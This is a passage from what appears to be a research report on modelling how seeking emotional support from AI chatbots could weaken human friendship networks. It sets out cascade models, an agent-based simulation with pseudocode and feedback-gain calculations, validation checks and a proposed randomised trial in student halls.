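Most of these people, however, probably met their friends again on Facebook, which became more attractive with every friend who moved there. A user who left iWiW when 45% of her friends remained was leaving both because the others had gone and because she could find them elsewhere. A chatbot doesn't offer that second reason, because Jonas cannot find Mira by opening one. The collapse of iWiW shows that people do leave when enough of their friends have left, but it probably overstates how fast people would stop confiding in each other.

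### When people stop going out

The published model closest to friendship is about withdrawal from social life altogether. In *Online Networks, Social Interaction and Segregation* (Antoci, Sabatini and Sarracino, 2016), people choose between meeting others face to face, combining such meetings with social networking sites, and keeping to work and private entertainment. More rewarding choices become more common. The reward for keeping to oneself is fixed, while the reward for socializing depends on how many other people want company.

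Leaving the networking sites aside, the tipping point is short to derive. Let α be the value of time alone, l the share of time that sociable people have free for company, and η the value of company when it is certain. If a share x of the population is sociable, time spent looking for company is worth η × l × x, so it beats time alone only when

x > α/(ηl).

With α = 1, l = 0.5 and η = 5, the tipping point is reached when 40% of people are sociable, so a town where half are sociable will become more sociable. If a chatbot makes time alone 50% more valuable (α = 1.5), the tipping point rises to 60% and the same town becomes less and less sociable, even though nobody enjoys company any less.

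In the model, the state in which everyone is isolated is always stable. Antoci and colleagues call it a social poverty trap. Nobody can escape it alone, although everyone would be better off in a sociable outcome whenever one is also stable. *The ecology of social interactions in online and offline environments* (2016) presents a companion model that adds rude behaviour online and has the same trap. The paper concludes that changing what people gain from each choice may not be enough to prevent it.

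These models always contain the trap because people in them meet at random, so going out is worth nothing when nobody else is sociable. Random meeting also makes the models, like the one built to explain the microfinance villages, a better fit for common rooms than for close friendships. The microfinance model can avoid the trap, though, because the people in it also enjoy going out for its own sake.

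### Models of AI adoption from 2026

Several papers published in 2026 model whether AI use can change a society in ways that are hard to reverse. The models cover skills, knowledge and the quality of work, not friendship, and none of them includes ties between individual people.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which people choose between working unaided and relying on AI. Skilled people gain more from working unaided, and skill grows with practice and fades without it. Relying on AI gives a fixed benefit minus a penalty that grows as more people use it, because their work becomes alike and less original. If the loss of skill outweighs this penalty by enough, the society has two stable states, one with little AI use and high skill, the other with heavy AI use and low skill.

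People switch to AI more readily than they switch back. In the simplest version of the model, where unaided work by a fully skilled person is worth 1, people switch to AI in large numbers when its benefit rises above about 0.93, but return to unaided work only if that benefit falls below about 0.33. The gap is smaller when the model tracks each person's skill, because people who keep working unaided keep their skill even as the average falls, so they have less reason to switch. In one such simulation, where skills changed about as fast as habits, the switching points were about 0.96 and 0.79.

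If a similar process applied to emotional support, lock-in might be stronger. Jonas can stay good at mental arithmetic while everyone around him uses a calculator, but he cannot keep up a friendship with Mira by himself, so holding out protects him less. The penalty for unoriginal work also has no obvious counterpart, since comfort from a chatbot is worth no less to Mira when her neighbours get the same. This is an inference by analogy, though, and the model leaves out everything that helps people keep or replace a friend.

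A society can also end up worse off without crossing a tipping point. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, studied pairs who produce something together and share the benefit. Each person can do the work, leave it to AI or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort, but its output gets worse as more people use it, because developers train new models on the output of old ones. For any given levels of effort and benefit, the population has only one stable outcome.

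In one of their examples, partners who both do the work themselves each get a benefit of 4.5 at a cost of 2, for a net benefit of 2.5. Using AI costs only 1.5, so people begin to use it, and the quality of its output falls until both choices give the same net benefit. That happens when half the population uses AI and partners who both use it each get a benefit of 3.5. The average benefit is then 4 and the average cost 1.75, so everyone ends up with a net benefit of 2.25. Average welfare rises at first but settles below its original level of 2.5. Baumann and colleagues proved that this loss always occurs when people would do a task without AI and some still do it themselves after AI arrives.

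The loss comes from the declining quality of AI models, which has little to do with friendship. But the same structure may apply to friendship, because each user saves some effort and passes part of the harm to a partner. The argument about habit may apply too. In that argument, when people have to use the same approach for trivial and important tasks, AI use spreads from tasks where it helps to tasks where it does harm. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day might come to ask it about her marriage.

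A third model, in *The partial adoption trap* (2026), also has two stable states and a tipping point, but it describes health care, and the bad outcome is that people adopt AI only halfway. Two stable states are common in models where the value of a choice depends on how many others make it. Finding them in a model of friendship would show little until someone had measured how much the value of people's choices depends on what others choose.

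### What makes friendship harder to unravel

A user of iWiW was either on the site or off it, but friends usually have several reasons to be in touch. If Mira stops telling Jonas about her manager, they still have football on Thursdays, and he still counts as a contact who stayed. Withdrawals spread through the group of six only because its members do nothing together except confide. Friends in the Dutch panel who met in several settings were also less likely to lose touch, though the loss of advice ties in the Indian villages suggests that this protection is incomplete.

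People also replace lost ties. When Mira leaves the ring of six, Jonas and Tom each have room for one more friend. If they start confiding in each other, the remaining five form a smaller ring in which everyone has two friends, and the new tie keeps the other four from breaking. The phone records suggest that people tend to keep a steady number of ties, so models in which people can only leave omit this repair and overestimate cascades.

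People can't always replace a friend who withdraws. Jonas and Tom were connected only through Mira, who is no longer there to introduce them, and Jonas has to find Tom before he gives up on Petra. A chatbot may also take up some of the time and attention he would need for a new friend.

Relatives can also stop a cascade. If each of the six has a sister who will always listen, each needs only one friend from the ring, so nobody else leaves when Mira does. Computer scientists study a similar effect using "anchors", members who stay whatever the others do. *Preventing Unraveling in Social Networks Gets Harder* (2013) describes the hope that a few anchors can keep a large group engaged. The effect depends on where the anchors are in the network. If Jonas and Tom were anchors, everyone in the ring but Mira would stay, but if only Jonas were an anchor, the other four would still leave one after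 another.

The school leavers' lasting ties to relatives are evidence that kinship can play this part, and so is La Ferrara's (2003) study of informal credit among kin in Ghana. Because a community can hold a defaulter's children to account, people have reason to repay even a lender they do not expect to deal with again. Outside alternatives cannot easily dissolve an obligation that passes to the borrower's children. But people do not always confide in relatives who reliably turn up, and some people have no relatives to call.

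Cascades therefore seem most likely in groups where people share one activity, can easily leave, and have no family ties to one another. Examples include a class group chat for homework questions, an online forum, a peer-support evening, and the people who meet on a bench outside an office to complain about work. Each needs a minimum number of regulars, and newcomers who find it empty do not come back. Such groups could collapse within months while their members' existing close friendships hardly changed, though some members would have met their next close friend there.

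## Building an agent-based model of support-seeking

In the cascade models, a friend either stays or leaves, but real friendships weaken gradually, and someone who loses touch with one friend can turn to another. An agent-based model can include both gradual weakening and turning to other friends, because each simulated person has their own friends and makes their own choices. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an agent-based model that links seeking support from AI to the weakening of human ties, but researchers have modelled most of the parts separately.

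The model below combines those parts as an illustration. Its numbers are simple for ease of arithmetic and are not fitted to data, so the results show what follows from the assumptions, not how large the effect is in a real society.

### The people, their ties and their worries

The simulation has 5,000 people, each with about 12 others they could turn to. Friends often know each other, so purely random links would give an unrealistic network. The method Török and Kertész used to simulate iWiW also works here. They created 40% of the links at random and the rest by placing triangles of three mutual friends.

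The model also needs ties of different strengths. Sutcliffe, Dunbar and Wang (2016), in *Modelling the Evolution of Social Structure*, describe a typical person as having about 5 strong ties, 10 medium ones and 135 weak ones. To find conditions that would produce this pattern, they simulated 300 agents who divided their time between socialising and finding food. They ran the simulation 3,125 times with different weights on five costs and benefits, and only 29 runs came close to the human pattern. In 80% of runs, agents ended up with about one strong tie and seven medium ones. Simulated people can therefore have few close friends for reasons unrelated to AI, so a researcher should check that the rules preserve close ties before adding a chatbot.

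The network also needs time to settle. *Social Network Analysis and Validation of an Agent-Based Model* (2023) describes a simulation of friendship among 20,000 people in Cincinnati. Everyone began with random friends, most of whom they never spent time with, so the number of friendships collapsed around day 25 before new ones formed. If a chatbot had been introduced on the first day, it would have seemed to cause the collapse. The model here therefore runs for three years without AI. Tie strength has a half-life of six months, so this brings ties to within 2% of their resting strength.

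Worries arrive at random, about one a week for the average person and more for some. Without AI, each person would keep some of them private. Taking these worries to AI doesn't replace a conversation with a friend, so the model counts them separately.

### Whom to ask

Pujol, Flache and colleagues (2005), in *How Can Social Networks Ever Become Complex?*, simulated mutual support, drawing on the exchange theories of Blau and Homans. Each agent has an expertise between 0 and 1. An agent with expertise x who exchanges advice with one of expertise y gains B(1 − x)y and loses E·x(1 − y), where B is the benefit of a unit of advice and E is the effort of giving it. Agents mostly return to the partners who have given them the best results, but sometimes try someone new.

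With B = 1 and E = 0.5, an expert at 0.8 gains 0.06 and loses 0.28 from dealing with a novice at 0.3, so the expert declines. Two agents at 0.5 each gain 0.25 and lose 0.125, so they continue. The rule produces the pairs of equals that Blau observed among the law-enforcement agents.

The model gives an implausible result once a chatbot is available. The chatbot needs no support in return, so an agent at 0.5 gets the same net 0.125 from a chatbot with an expertise of only 0.25. Agents who compare only payoffs would leave their friends for a chatbot half as good. They would also switch completely, because they usually choose the partner that has given them the highest payoff. But in the 28-day ChatGPT trial, most people still chose a person at the end.

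The model here uses a gradual choice that depends on a person's ties. The chance that someone takes a worry to AI instead of a friend is

p = logistic(a − KW), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

W is the total strength of the person's ties divided by its value before AI, so it starts at 1. The pull of AI, a, covers everything that makes a chatbot attractive, such as its patience and its availability at night. K is how strongly the choice depends on W. With a = 0.21 and K = 2, someone whose W has fallen to 0.8 takes 20% of their worries to AI, and the share rises to 27% if W falls to 0.6.

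People who turn to a friend choose one with probability proportional to the strength of the tie. As in Pujol and colleagues' simulation, each friend can handle only a limited number of requests at once, so some requests fail.

### How ties strengthen, fade and end

Each answered request adds β to a tie, and ties fade at the rate α. Small coding choices can change the result. In the version that Zuo and Porter analysed, a tie gains 1 in a time step with contact and fades only in steps without it. With a 10% chance of contact per step and α = 0.05, the average strength is 2.28. If ties also fade in steps with contact, it is 2.05. The difference shrinks as time steps get shorter.

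The shape of the decline matters more. With no real-world reference for it, the Cincinnati simulation was run with two rules. Under the first, a friendship without contact loses a fixed amount of strength each day. At the slowest rate tested, 0.025 a day, it drops from full strength to the cutoff of 0.3 in 28 days. Under the second, strong friendships lose strength more slowly, and the same drop takes five to seven months at the same rate. Doubling the fixed daily loss left only about 8,000 of the 20,000 people with any friends, but changing the number of meetings needed to make a friend hardly affected the network.

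Ties can also end abruptly, through a quarrel or a move. In *Modeling the Role of Relationship Fading and Breakup in Social Network Formation*, Murase, Jo and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 people and compared gradual fading with sudden endings that affect strong and weak ties alike. Fading separated the network into tight groups whose members had ties of similar strength, while sudden endings produced a network where strong and weak ties existed side by side, which fits phone records better. They concluded that sudden endings shape social networks more than fading does.

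If so, a lack of contact is not the main reason friendships end. The loop can still operate, because diverting requests lowers the average strength of ties by the same proportion whether ties fade gradually or end suddenly. Suppose each tie has a fixed chance of ending every week, and its requests then go to a new friend whose tie starts from nothing. Ties that receive 20% fewer requests build up 20% less strength before they end, so the average is still 20% lower. Only the distribution differs, because fading weakens every tie slightly, while a sudden ending removes all of one tie's strength. The model here includes both processes.

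New ties follow rules from a 2001 model by Jin, Girvan and Newman. People sometimes meet strangers but more often friends of friends, and each person has a maximum number of ties. Spalding, Jayles and colleagues (2025), in *Survey-Based Calibration of the One-Community and Two-Community Social Network Models*, fitted a version of that model to a survey of 2,057 people in Singapore about their phone messages. Over six months, the typical respondent gained about three contacts and lost about two. In a simulated lockdown, the network recovered within one to two months.

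That is probably too fast for friendships in which people confide. Spalding and colleagues counted anyone the respondent had not messaged for three months as lost, and a new phone contact is not yet a confidant. They also ran the survey just after Singapore lifted its pandemic restrictions, when people were rebuilding their networks. *Turnover in close friendships* notes that researchers know relatively little about how fast people replace members of their networks. In the model, a new tie therefore starts weak and grows only if the two people bring each other their worries.

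### What people learn about AI

According to Shi and colleagues, many people discover AI support by accident, when a practical question to a general-purpose assistant turns into a conversation about feelings. In the model, people who already use AI for work therefore have a small chance each week of a first supportive conversation, whether or not they are lonely.

The pull of AI also varies between people. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or emotional support from it. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 30-year-old had about 1.8 times the odds of a 60-year-old. The model gives young people and heavy users a higher value of a.

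Each conversation can then change the next choice. Shi and colleagues measured this effect in the laboratory, and the difference they found, between 70.1% and 45.5% choosing AI, is about 1 in log-odds. The model adds a habit term, λm, to the pull of AI, where m is the share of a person's recent worries that went to AI and λ is at most about 1. λ is probably smaller when the alternative is a friend instead of a stranger.

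### One simulated week

The rules fit together as follows.

```
create 5,000 people and their ties, with no AI

for each week:
    from week 157, give a share f of the people access to AI

    for each tie between i and j:
        strength[i,j] = strength[i,j] * exp(-alpha)
        with chance delta, end the tie

    for each person i, in random order:
        for each worry that arrives (n a week on average):
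            if i would tell nobody about it:
                if i uses AI, take it to AI
            else:
                W = total strength of i's ties / total before AI
                if i uses AI:
                    p = logistic(a[i] + lambda*habit[i] - K*W)
                else:
                    p = 0
                with chance p, take it to AI
                otherwise:
                    pick friend j, with chance proportional to strength[i,j]
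                    if j has time, add beta to strength[i,j]
            after a talk with AI, with chance r:
                contact a friend and add beta to that tie
        habit[i] = share of i's recent worries that went to AI

    end ties weaker than the minimum
    let people with room for more ties meet friends of friends and strangers
    record the outputs
```

| Setting | Meaning | Illustrative value |
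|---|---|---|
| n | Worries per person | 1 a week |
| β | Strength added by each answered request | 1 |
| α | Rate at which ties fade | 0.027 a week (half-life of six months) |
| δ | Chance that a tie ends abruptly | 0.003 a week |
| a | Pull of AI | 0.21 on average |
| K | Sensitivity of the choice to ties | 2 |
| λ | Strength of habit | 0, then 1 |
| r | Chance that a talk with AI leads to contact with a friend | 0, then 0.1 |

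The value for abrupt endings comes from a study that Murase and colleagues cite, in which people dropped one relationship every 7.2 months on average. For someone with 12 ties, that is about 14% of ties a year.

The most important outputs are the diversion share, the tie strength of users and of non-users, and the number of people who have nobody to turn to. The model should also record losses at each distance from the nearest AI user, because effects may spread beyond direct friends. Takano, Yokotani and colleagues (2026), in *Network-distance decay of perceived online social support*, studied Pigg Party, a Japanese app in which people meet as avatars. How supported one person felt was associated with how supported others felt later, up to six steps away in the network. The association faded more slowly with distance than a single exponential curve would predict. In their simulations, well-connected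 people could produce this pattern because they reach others by many routes.

This is weak evidence that support spreads that far. For users who had not answered the survey, Takano and colleagues estimated how supported they felt from their behaviour in the app, but the method explained only 12% of the variation among people who had answered. As with loneliness, the pattern could also arise because friends resemble each other.

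Because chance decides who meets whom in the simulation, a researcher should run each setting many times and report the spread of outcomes. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates people who delegate their skills to AI and finds that random noise blurs the boundary between keeping and losing those skills.

### The average case

If everyone were the same, two equations could replace the simulation. The average tie strength w changes as

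dw/dt = βn(1 − p) − αw.

As in the tie-decay formula, tie strength settles where gain and loss are equal, which here is w = βn(1 − p)/α. Dividing by the strength without AI, βn/α, rescales this to w = 1 − p.

Putting this into the choice rule gives an equation with p on both sides:

p = logistic(a − K(1 − p)).

Suppose something raises p by a small amount Δ. Ties fall by Δ, so the term inside the logistic function rises by KΔ. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so p rises by a further Kp(1 − p)Δ. The feedback gain is therefore

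g = Kp(1 − p).

With K = 2 and p = 20%, g = 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.32) = 1.47. A push that would move 2% of requests to AI if ties stayed the same therefore moves about 3%.

Feedback also slows the response. Near its resting point, the population approaches it at the rate α(1 − g) instead of α, so a half-life of 6 months becomes 6/0.68 = 8.8 months. With g = 0.8, the half-life would be two and a half years. Studies therefore need to run longer to measure the full effect when feedback is stronger.

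The product p(1 − p) is never larger than 1/4, which it reaches when half of all requests go to AI. A tipping point therefore needs K above 4. With K = 6, where the population ends up depends on where it starts:

| Pull of AI (a) | Final diversion share, starting from low use | Final diversion share, starting from high use |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4% | 4% |
| 3.0 | 7% | 93% |
| 3.5 | 96% | 96% |

At a = 3, diversion can settle near 7% or near 93%, depending on whether it starts below or above 50%. If AI slowly becomes more attractive, diversion rises gradually from the lower level to about 21% as a approaches 3.42, then climbs to 96% without any further increase in a. To reverse this, a would have to fall below 2.58, well under the 3.42 at which the climb began.

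A K above 4 is a demanding condition, because someone with no ties would need more than e⁴ ≈ 55 times the odds of choosing AI as someone with full ties. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's poll, the least sociable group had 1.5 times the most sociable group's odds of having discussed their feelings with AI, and 2.3 times its odds of having used AI when lonely. If the least sociable people had half the tie strength of the most sociable, K would be between 0.8 and 1.7. This estimate is crude because the poll measured whether people had ever done these things, not what share of their worries they took to AI. It would also be too high if lonely people prefer AI for reasons other than weak ties.

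Habit allows tipping at a lower K. Adding the term λp to the pull of AI makes the combined gain (K + λ)p(1 − p), so tipping needs K + λ above 4. With λ = 1, a K just over 3 is enough. At p = 20%, habit alone contributes 0.16, less than the 0.25 that the laboratory figures suggested earlier. The laboratory figure was higher because opinion was closely divided between AI and people, so a small push changed many answers.

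Differences between people, by contrast, reduce the average gain, which equals K × [p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)], where p̄ is the average diversion share. Suppose half the population takes 5% of its worries to AI and the other half 35%. The average share is still 20%, but the average gain drops from 0.32 to 0.275. In the extreme case, a fifth of people take everything to AI and the rest take nothing, and the gain is zero because nobody divides their worries between AI and other people. Actual use is very uneven, since far more people have tried AI support than use it weekly. *The enrichment paradox* reports a similar result for skills. Its averaged equations overstated the loss compared with its agent-based version, in which some people kept their skills while others lost them.

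### Two people feed each tie

The average case hides who loses. A tie between two people depends on the requests of both, so if each supplies half, its strength is

w = 1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that the two people take to AI. Suppose half the population takes 20% of its worries to AI and the other half never uses it. A tie between two users settles at 0.8, a tie between a user and a non-user at 0.9, and a tie between two non-users stays at 1. If users and non-users mix freely, half of everyone's friends are users. Users then lose 15% of their tie strength on average and non-users lose 5%, so a quarter of the total loss falls on people who never touched a chatbot.

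When a share f of the population uses AI, non-users bear (1 − f)/2 of the loss. If 10% of people use it, non-users bear 45% of the loss, but each loses only 1% of their tie strength, too little to notice. The non-users' share also depends on who befriends whom. If 80% of users' friends are users and 80% of non-users' friends are non-users, then in the evenly split population users lose 18% of their tie strength and non-users lose 2%.

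Jonas may become a user himself. If he is willing to try a chatbot, a 5% loss of tie strength raises his odds of taking a given worry to AI by about 10% when K = 2. This spillover completes the feedback loop, but it is modest at these values.

Half of a person's feedback now depends on their friends. If Mira alone starts using AI, her ties respond to only half of her diversion, so her gain is 0.16 instead of 0.32 and her multiplier is 1.19 instead of 1.47. A trial that recruits people who don't know each other would measure a multiplier close to the smaller one.

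The difference is greater near a tipping point. With K = 6 and a = 3, a user whose friends all avoid AI settles at about 5.5% diversion, even after starting from heavy use, because her friends keep bringing her their worries and this draws her back to them. A group in which everyone uses AI can stay at 93%. So a population could contain groups that have tipped even though every individual, tested separately, seems safe.

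### When people replace ties, and when AI sends them back

The table shows how the results change under different assumptions. In every row, K = 2 and p = 20%.

| Version of the model | Gain | Multiplier | K needed for a tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | 0.32 | 1.47 | 4 |
| Habit added (λ = 1) | 0.48 | 1.92 | 3 |
| People make up half of lost contact | 0.16 | 1.19 | 8 |
| Close and weak ties differ | 0.17 | 1.21 | 7.4 |
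| One AI conversation in ten leads to a friend | 0.21 | 1.27 | 6 |
| Each contact resets a tie instead of adding to it | 0.11 | 1.13 | 4 |

Replacing one friend with another does not change the average case. If Jonas takes his worries to his cousin instead of Mira, each request still adds β to one of his ties, so their total strength stays the same. The loop weakens only if people who hear less from their friends seek out more company than they otherwise would, for instance by ringing the cousin just to chat. If they make up a share ρ of the lost contact this way, g becomes (1 − ρ)Kp(1 − p). With ρ = 0.5, the population with K = 6 and a = 3 no longer has two possible outcomes, and everyone settles at about 5.5%.

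The equation probably makes replacement look too easy, because it gives ten requests to a new friend the same weight as ten to an old one. People may also find replacements more slowly in a divided society. In Spalding and colleagues' earlier simulations, the population took longer to recover from a lockdown when it consisted of two communities with few links between them. AI users and non-users could form two such communities if they began to mix less.

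Close and weak ties differ mainly in how much they depend on support requests. Suppose close ties make up 60% of a person's total tie strength and get 30% of their strength from requests, with the rest coming from shared meals, family events and football. Weak ties make up the other 40% and get 90% of their strength from requests. When p is 20%, close ties lose 6% of their strength and weak ties lose 18%. Total tie strength falls by 10.8%, rather than the 20% it would fall if all of it came from requests, and weak ties account for two thirds of the loss.

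Weak ties also decline faster than close ones. With a half-life of six months for weak ties and four years for close ones, weak ties would have lost about 13.5% after a year and close ties only 1%. In a one-year study, close friendships would appear almost untouched, although five sixths of their eventual loss was still to come. In the full simulation, losing weak ties could also reduce close friendships, because new close friendships develop from weak ties.

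The resetting rule is more misleading because a population that follows it would look safe for much longer. If each contact restores a tie to full strength, as in Jin, Girvan and Newman's model, a person with 12 friends who diverts 20% of worries loses only about 6% of tie strength. But this protection weakens as contact becomes rare. A tipping point still requires a K of only about 4, though it occurs near 80% diversion instead of 50%.

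Chatbots may also lead people back to their friends. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Does loving an AI companion sound crazy?* (2026), Dor Skuler, whose company makes ElliQ, a talking companion for older people, says he believes AI can nudge users to connect with family. This is the hope of someone who sells such a product, but the experiment in which people used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation suggests that it can happen.

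The effect depends on how many AI conversations replace a human one. Suppose that of every ten worries Mira takes to a chatbot, she would have told a friend about three and nobody about the other seven. If one of the ten conversations leads her to ring a friend, she has lost two calls instead of three, and the gain falls by a third. If three do, her ties lose nothing. If four do, g becomes about −0.11, and the chatbot strengthens her friendships. In general,

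g = (1 − r/d)Kp(1 − p),

where r is the share of AI conversations that lead to contact with a friend and d is the share that replace such contact. AI does no net harm to ties when r is at least as large as d. The gap-filling account of AI use implies a small d, so even an occasional nudge would be enough. If most AI conversations replace a friend, nearly every one would have to end with a call.

This assumes that a call the chatbot prompts strengthens a tie as much as the request the chatbot replaced. On the exchange account, a call in which Mira only tells Jonas about her week afterwards strengthens it less. If such a call adds only half as much strength, six conversations in ten would have to lead to a call to a friend to make up for three lost requests.

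## Testing the model and comparing remedies

The feedback gain of 0.32 in the average case came from settings chosen for easy arithmetic. Before anyone relies on the model's forecasts, researchers need to replace guesses with measurements where they can, show how much the remaining guesses affect the results, and check the results against data they did not use to set up the model.

### Measured settings and guessed ones

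The table starts from the average case, with a diversion share p of 20%, a K of 2 and no habit, and changes one setting at a time. The ranges are judgements about what the evidence allows.

| Setting | Evidence | Range | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which ties fade (α) | Surveys and phone records | Half-life of 6 months to 4 years | 0.32 throughout |
| Strength of habit (λ) | Laboratory choices between AI and a stranger | 0 to 1 | 0.32 to 0.48 |
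| Share of lost contact that people make up | Phone records show that people do this, but not how much | 0 to 50% | 0.32 to 0.16 |
| Calls to friends that AI prompts, per call it replaces | One experiment on difficult conversations | 0 to 1/3 | 0.32 to 0.21 |
| Diversion share (p) | Surveys of who uses AI, but not for how many worries | 5% to 35% | 0.10 to 0.46 |
| Sensitivity of the choice to ties (K) | A crude reading of one poll | 0.5 to 5 | 0.08 to 0.80 |

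The rate of fading is the parameter with the most data. It affects how quickly the population responds but not the gain. The population gets halfway through its response in about 9 months with the shorter half-life and about 6 years with the longer one.

Changing one setting at a time understates the uncertainty, because several guesses could be wrong in the same direction. The gain is about 0.01 when every setting is at the end of its range that weakens the loop, and about 1.4, well past the tipping point, when every setting is at the other end.

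A better procedure is to draw thousands of combinations at random from these ranges, run the simulation with each, and discard those whose results contradict known facts. Statisticians call one version of this approximate Bayesian computation. The forecast is the range of outcomes that the remaining combinations produce, and how often each occurs. If some of them still produce a negligible loop and others a runaway one, the researcher should report both possibilities instead of averaging them.

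### Why K matters most

The loop's gain can never exceed K/4, so if habit plays no part, the multiplier can never exceed 1/(1 − K/4), however attractive chatbots become. This limit is 1.33 when K is 1, 2 when K is 2, and 4 when K is 3. A reliable finding that K is about 1 would therefore rule out a tipping point without further evidence on p or α, unless habit were much stronger than the laboratory results suggest.

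Surveys cannot measure K, because people with strong ties and people with weak ties also differ in other ways. Measuring it requires an outside event that changes someone's ties, and a record of where that person takes their worries afterward. Suppose a student loses a tenth of her total tie strength when a close friend takes a job abroad. If she used to take 20% of her worries to AI, that share should rise to about 22% if K is 1 and 27% if K is 4. By a standard calculation, detecting the larger rise would take about 560 recorded worries from people who had lost a friend this way and another 560 from people who had not. Detecting the smaller rise would take nearly 10,000 from each group. The numbers needed in practice would be higher, because each person tends to take their worries to the same place.

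### Facts the model has to reproduce

Agreement with a single curve, such as the growth in chatbot use, is weak evidence for a model with this many settings. A credible version should reproduce all of the following facts with one set of values:

- People keep a fairly steady number of ties while replacing many of them.
- Each person divides calls among contacts in a stable way, even when the contacts change.
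- Friendships suffer more than family ties when contact falls, and new friendships end sooner than old ones.
- About one American adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support, and the share falls steeply with age.
- Average social use of chatbots did not change significantly over a year in Folk and Dunn's four-country panel.
- A month of personal conversations with ChatGPT moves stated preferences by about ten percentage points, but trials of that length find little or no change in contact with people.
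- People who give up AI for two weeks see more of others.

The current model would fail on the last of these. It simulates only worries, which made up a tiny share of the AI conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected, so sending them back to friends would hardly raise contact. Even if the share were larger, the model would produce the whole rise on the first day, whereas in the trial the gap in daily interactions widened by about 0.014 standard deviations a day. A better version would include practical questions and some delay while people get back into the habit of asking.

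The same trial offers a test of habit, because a model with strong habit predicts a lasting drop in use after a ban. Two weeks after the ban ended, the people who had given up AI for longer still reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the control group. But the groups did not differ clearly among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, so it is unclear whether the drop lasted.

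Researchers should also test the model on data they did not use to fit it. If they fit the model to the short trials and it correctly predicts the results of the year-long panel, its forecast for the next five years deserves some weight.

### Different mechanisms, same data

A model may pass all these tests and still be wrong about why people turn to AI. Suppose one version has a K of 2 and no habit, so people turn to AI because their ties have weakened. Another has a K of 0 and a habit strength λ of 2, so people turn to AI because they did so last time. With the same pull of AI, both versions settle at a diversion share of 20%, and ties lose 20% of their strength. If better chatbots then raise the pull of AI by 0.5, both versions forecast that the share will rise to 36%. Any mixture in which K and λ add up to 2 gives the same numbers.

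The versions of the model predict different effects from the same remedy. If a town starts weekly shared dinners that add a tenth to everyone's original tie strength, the diversion share falls to about 16% in the version driven by ties, stays at 20% in the version driven by habit, and falls to about 18% when K and λ both equal 1. Only an intervention that strengthens or weakens ties from outside can distinguish these versions, although timing gives a clue, since habits probably change within weeks and ties over months.

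### Simulated people who are language models

Some researchers now use language models instead of written rules to generate each simulated person's actions from a description of a character and a situation. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform on which a researcher can split a running simulation into two branches and change something in one of them. This would suit comparing the same town with and without chatbots. The platform's test cases include reproducing classic agent-based models, but matching another simulation is not evidence of how people behave.

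*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people. In an earlier experiment, hundreds of people in a network had repeatedly chosen whether to cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. The researchers gave nine openly available models the same networks, payoffs and rules. The models behaved very differently from one another, but the closest match to the human results, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the overall pattern, in which cooperation falls early and then levels off.

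The individual agents were less lifelike. On a grid where each player had four neighbours, people cooperated an average of 37% of the time, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The simulated players averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. They also responded differently from people to their neighbours' previous choices. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought the group's curve closer to the human one in the fixed networks, but the agents' decision rules still did not match people's.

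Both faults would matter in a model of support-seeking. The average gain falls as people differ more in how much they use AI, so agents who are too alike would make the loop look stronger than it is. How people respond to their neighbours' withdrawal corresponds to K, the most important setting.

The format of the instructions can also change the results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same strategic player in plain prose, in a bulleted list and in a table. In a ten-round game, changing the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points but moved another leading model's by only one, so a check on one model is little evidence about another. Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need stricter checks, and that simulations used to judge a policy need the strictest.

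Researchers also test agents on questions that psychologists have already answered. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reruns published experiments with simulated participants and finds that current agents fail to match human behaviour in specific ways. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) explains that the benchmark uses only findings supported by follow-up research, so that a mismatch can be attributed to the agents rather than to a doubtful original study. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists further checks, including one with 3,200 participants that compared a model's portrayal of a group with what members wrote and with what outsiders wrote when imagining them. A similar check could show whether a simulated lonely person resembles lonely people or other people's idea of them.

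An agent that must choose between a friend and a chatbot for support is itself a language model trained to be a helpful assistant. It might favour the chatbot, or recommend the friend because that sounds like good advice. Newer models than those in these tests may imitate people better, but researchers would need to check them against real decisions about whom to confide in, and few records of such decisions exist yet.

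### A trial with 60 student halls

The most informative evidence would come from a trial that randomises twice. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) explains that researchers usually first randomly assign each group a share of members to treat, then choose those members at random. Economists have used such designs to study cash transfers, school vouchers, loans and job-search help, according to *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026). *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) reports convincing evidence of spillover from a large programme to improve school attendance.

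Suppose that 60 student halls each have 50 members, all of whom use chatbots. Researchers randomly assign 20 halls to each of three conditions, in which 0%, 50% or 100% of members give up AI for a sixteen-week term. In the 50% halls, they also randomly choose the 25 members who give it up. Each student has ten worries a month, takes two of them to AI when it is available, and confides in no one outside the hall. The table shows the model's predictions before any feedback, with tie strength as a percentage of its level without AI.

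| Students | Number | Requests made to people, per month | Requests received, per month | Tie strength at end of term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI, 0% halls | 1,000 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Keep AI, 50% halls | 500 | 8 | 9 | 82 |
| Give up AI, 50% halls | 500 | 10 | 9 | 85 |
| Give up AI, 100% halls | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 87 |

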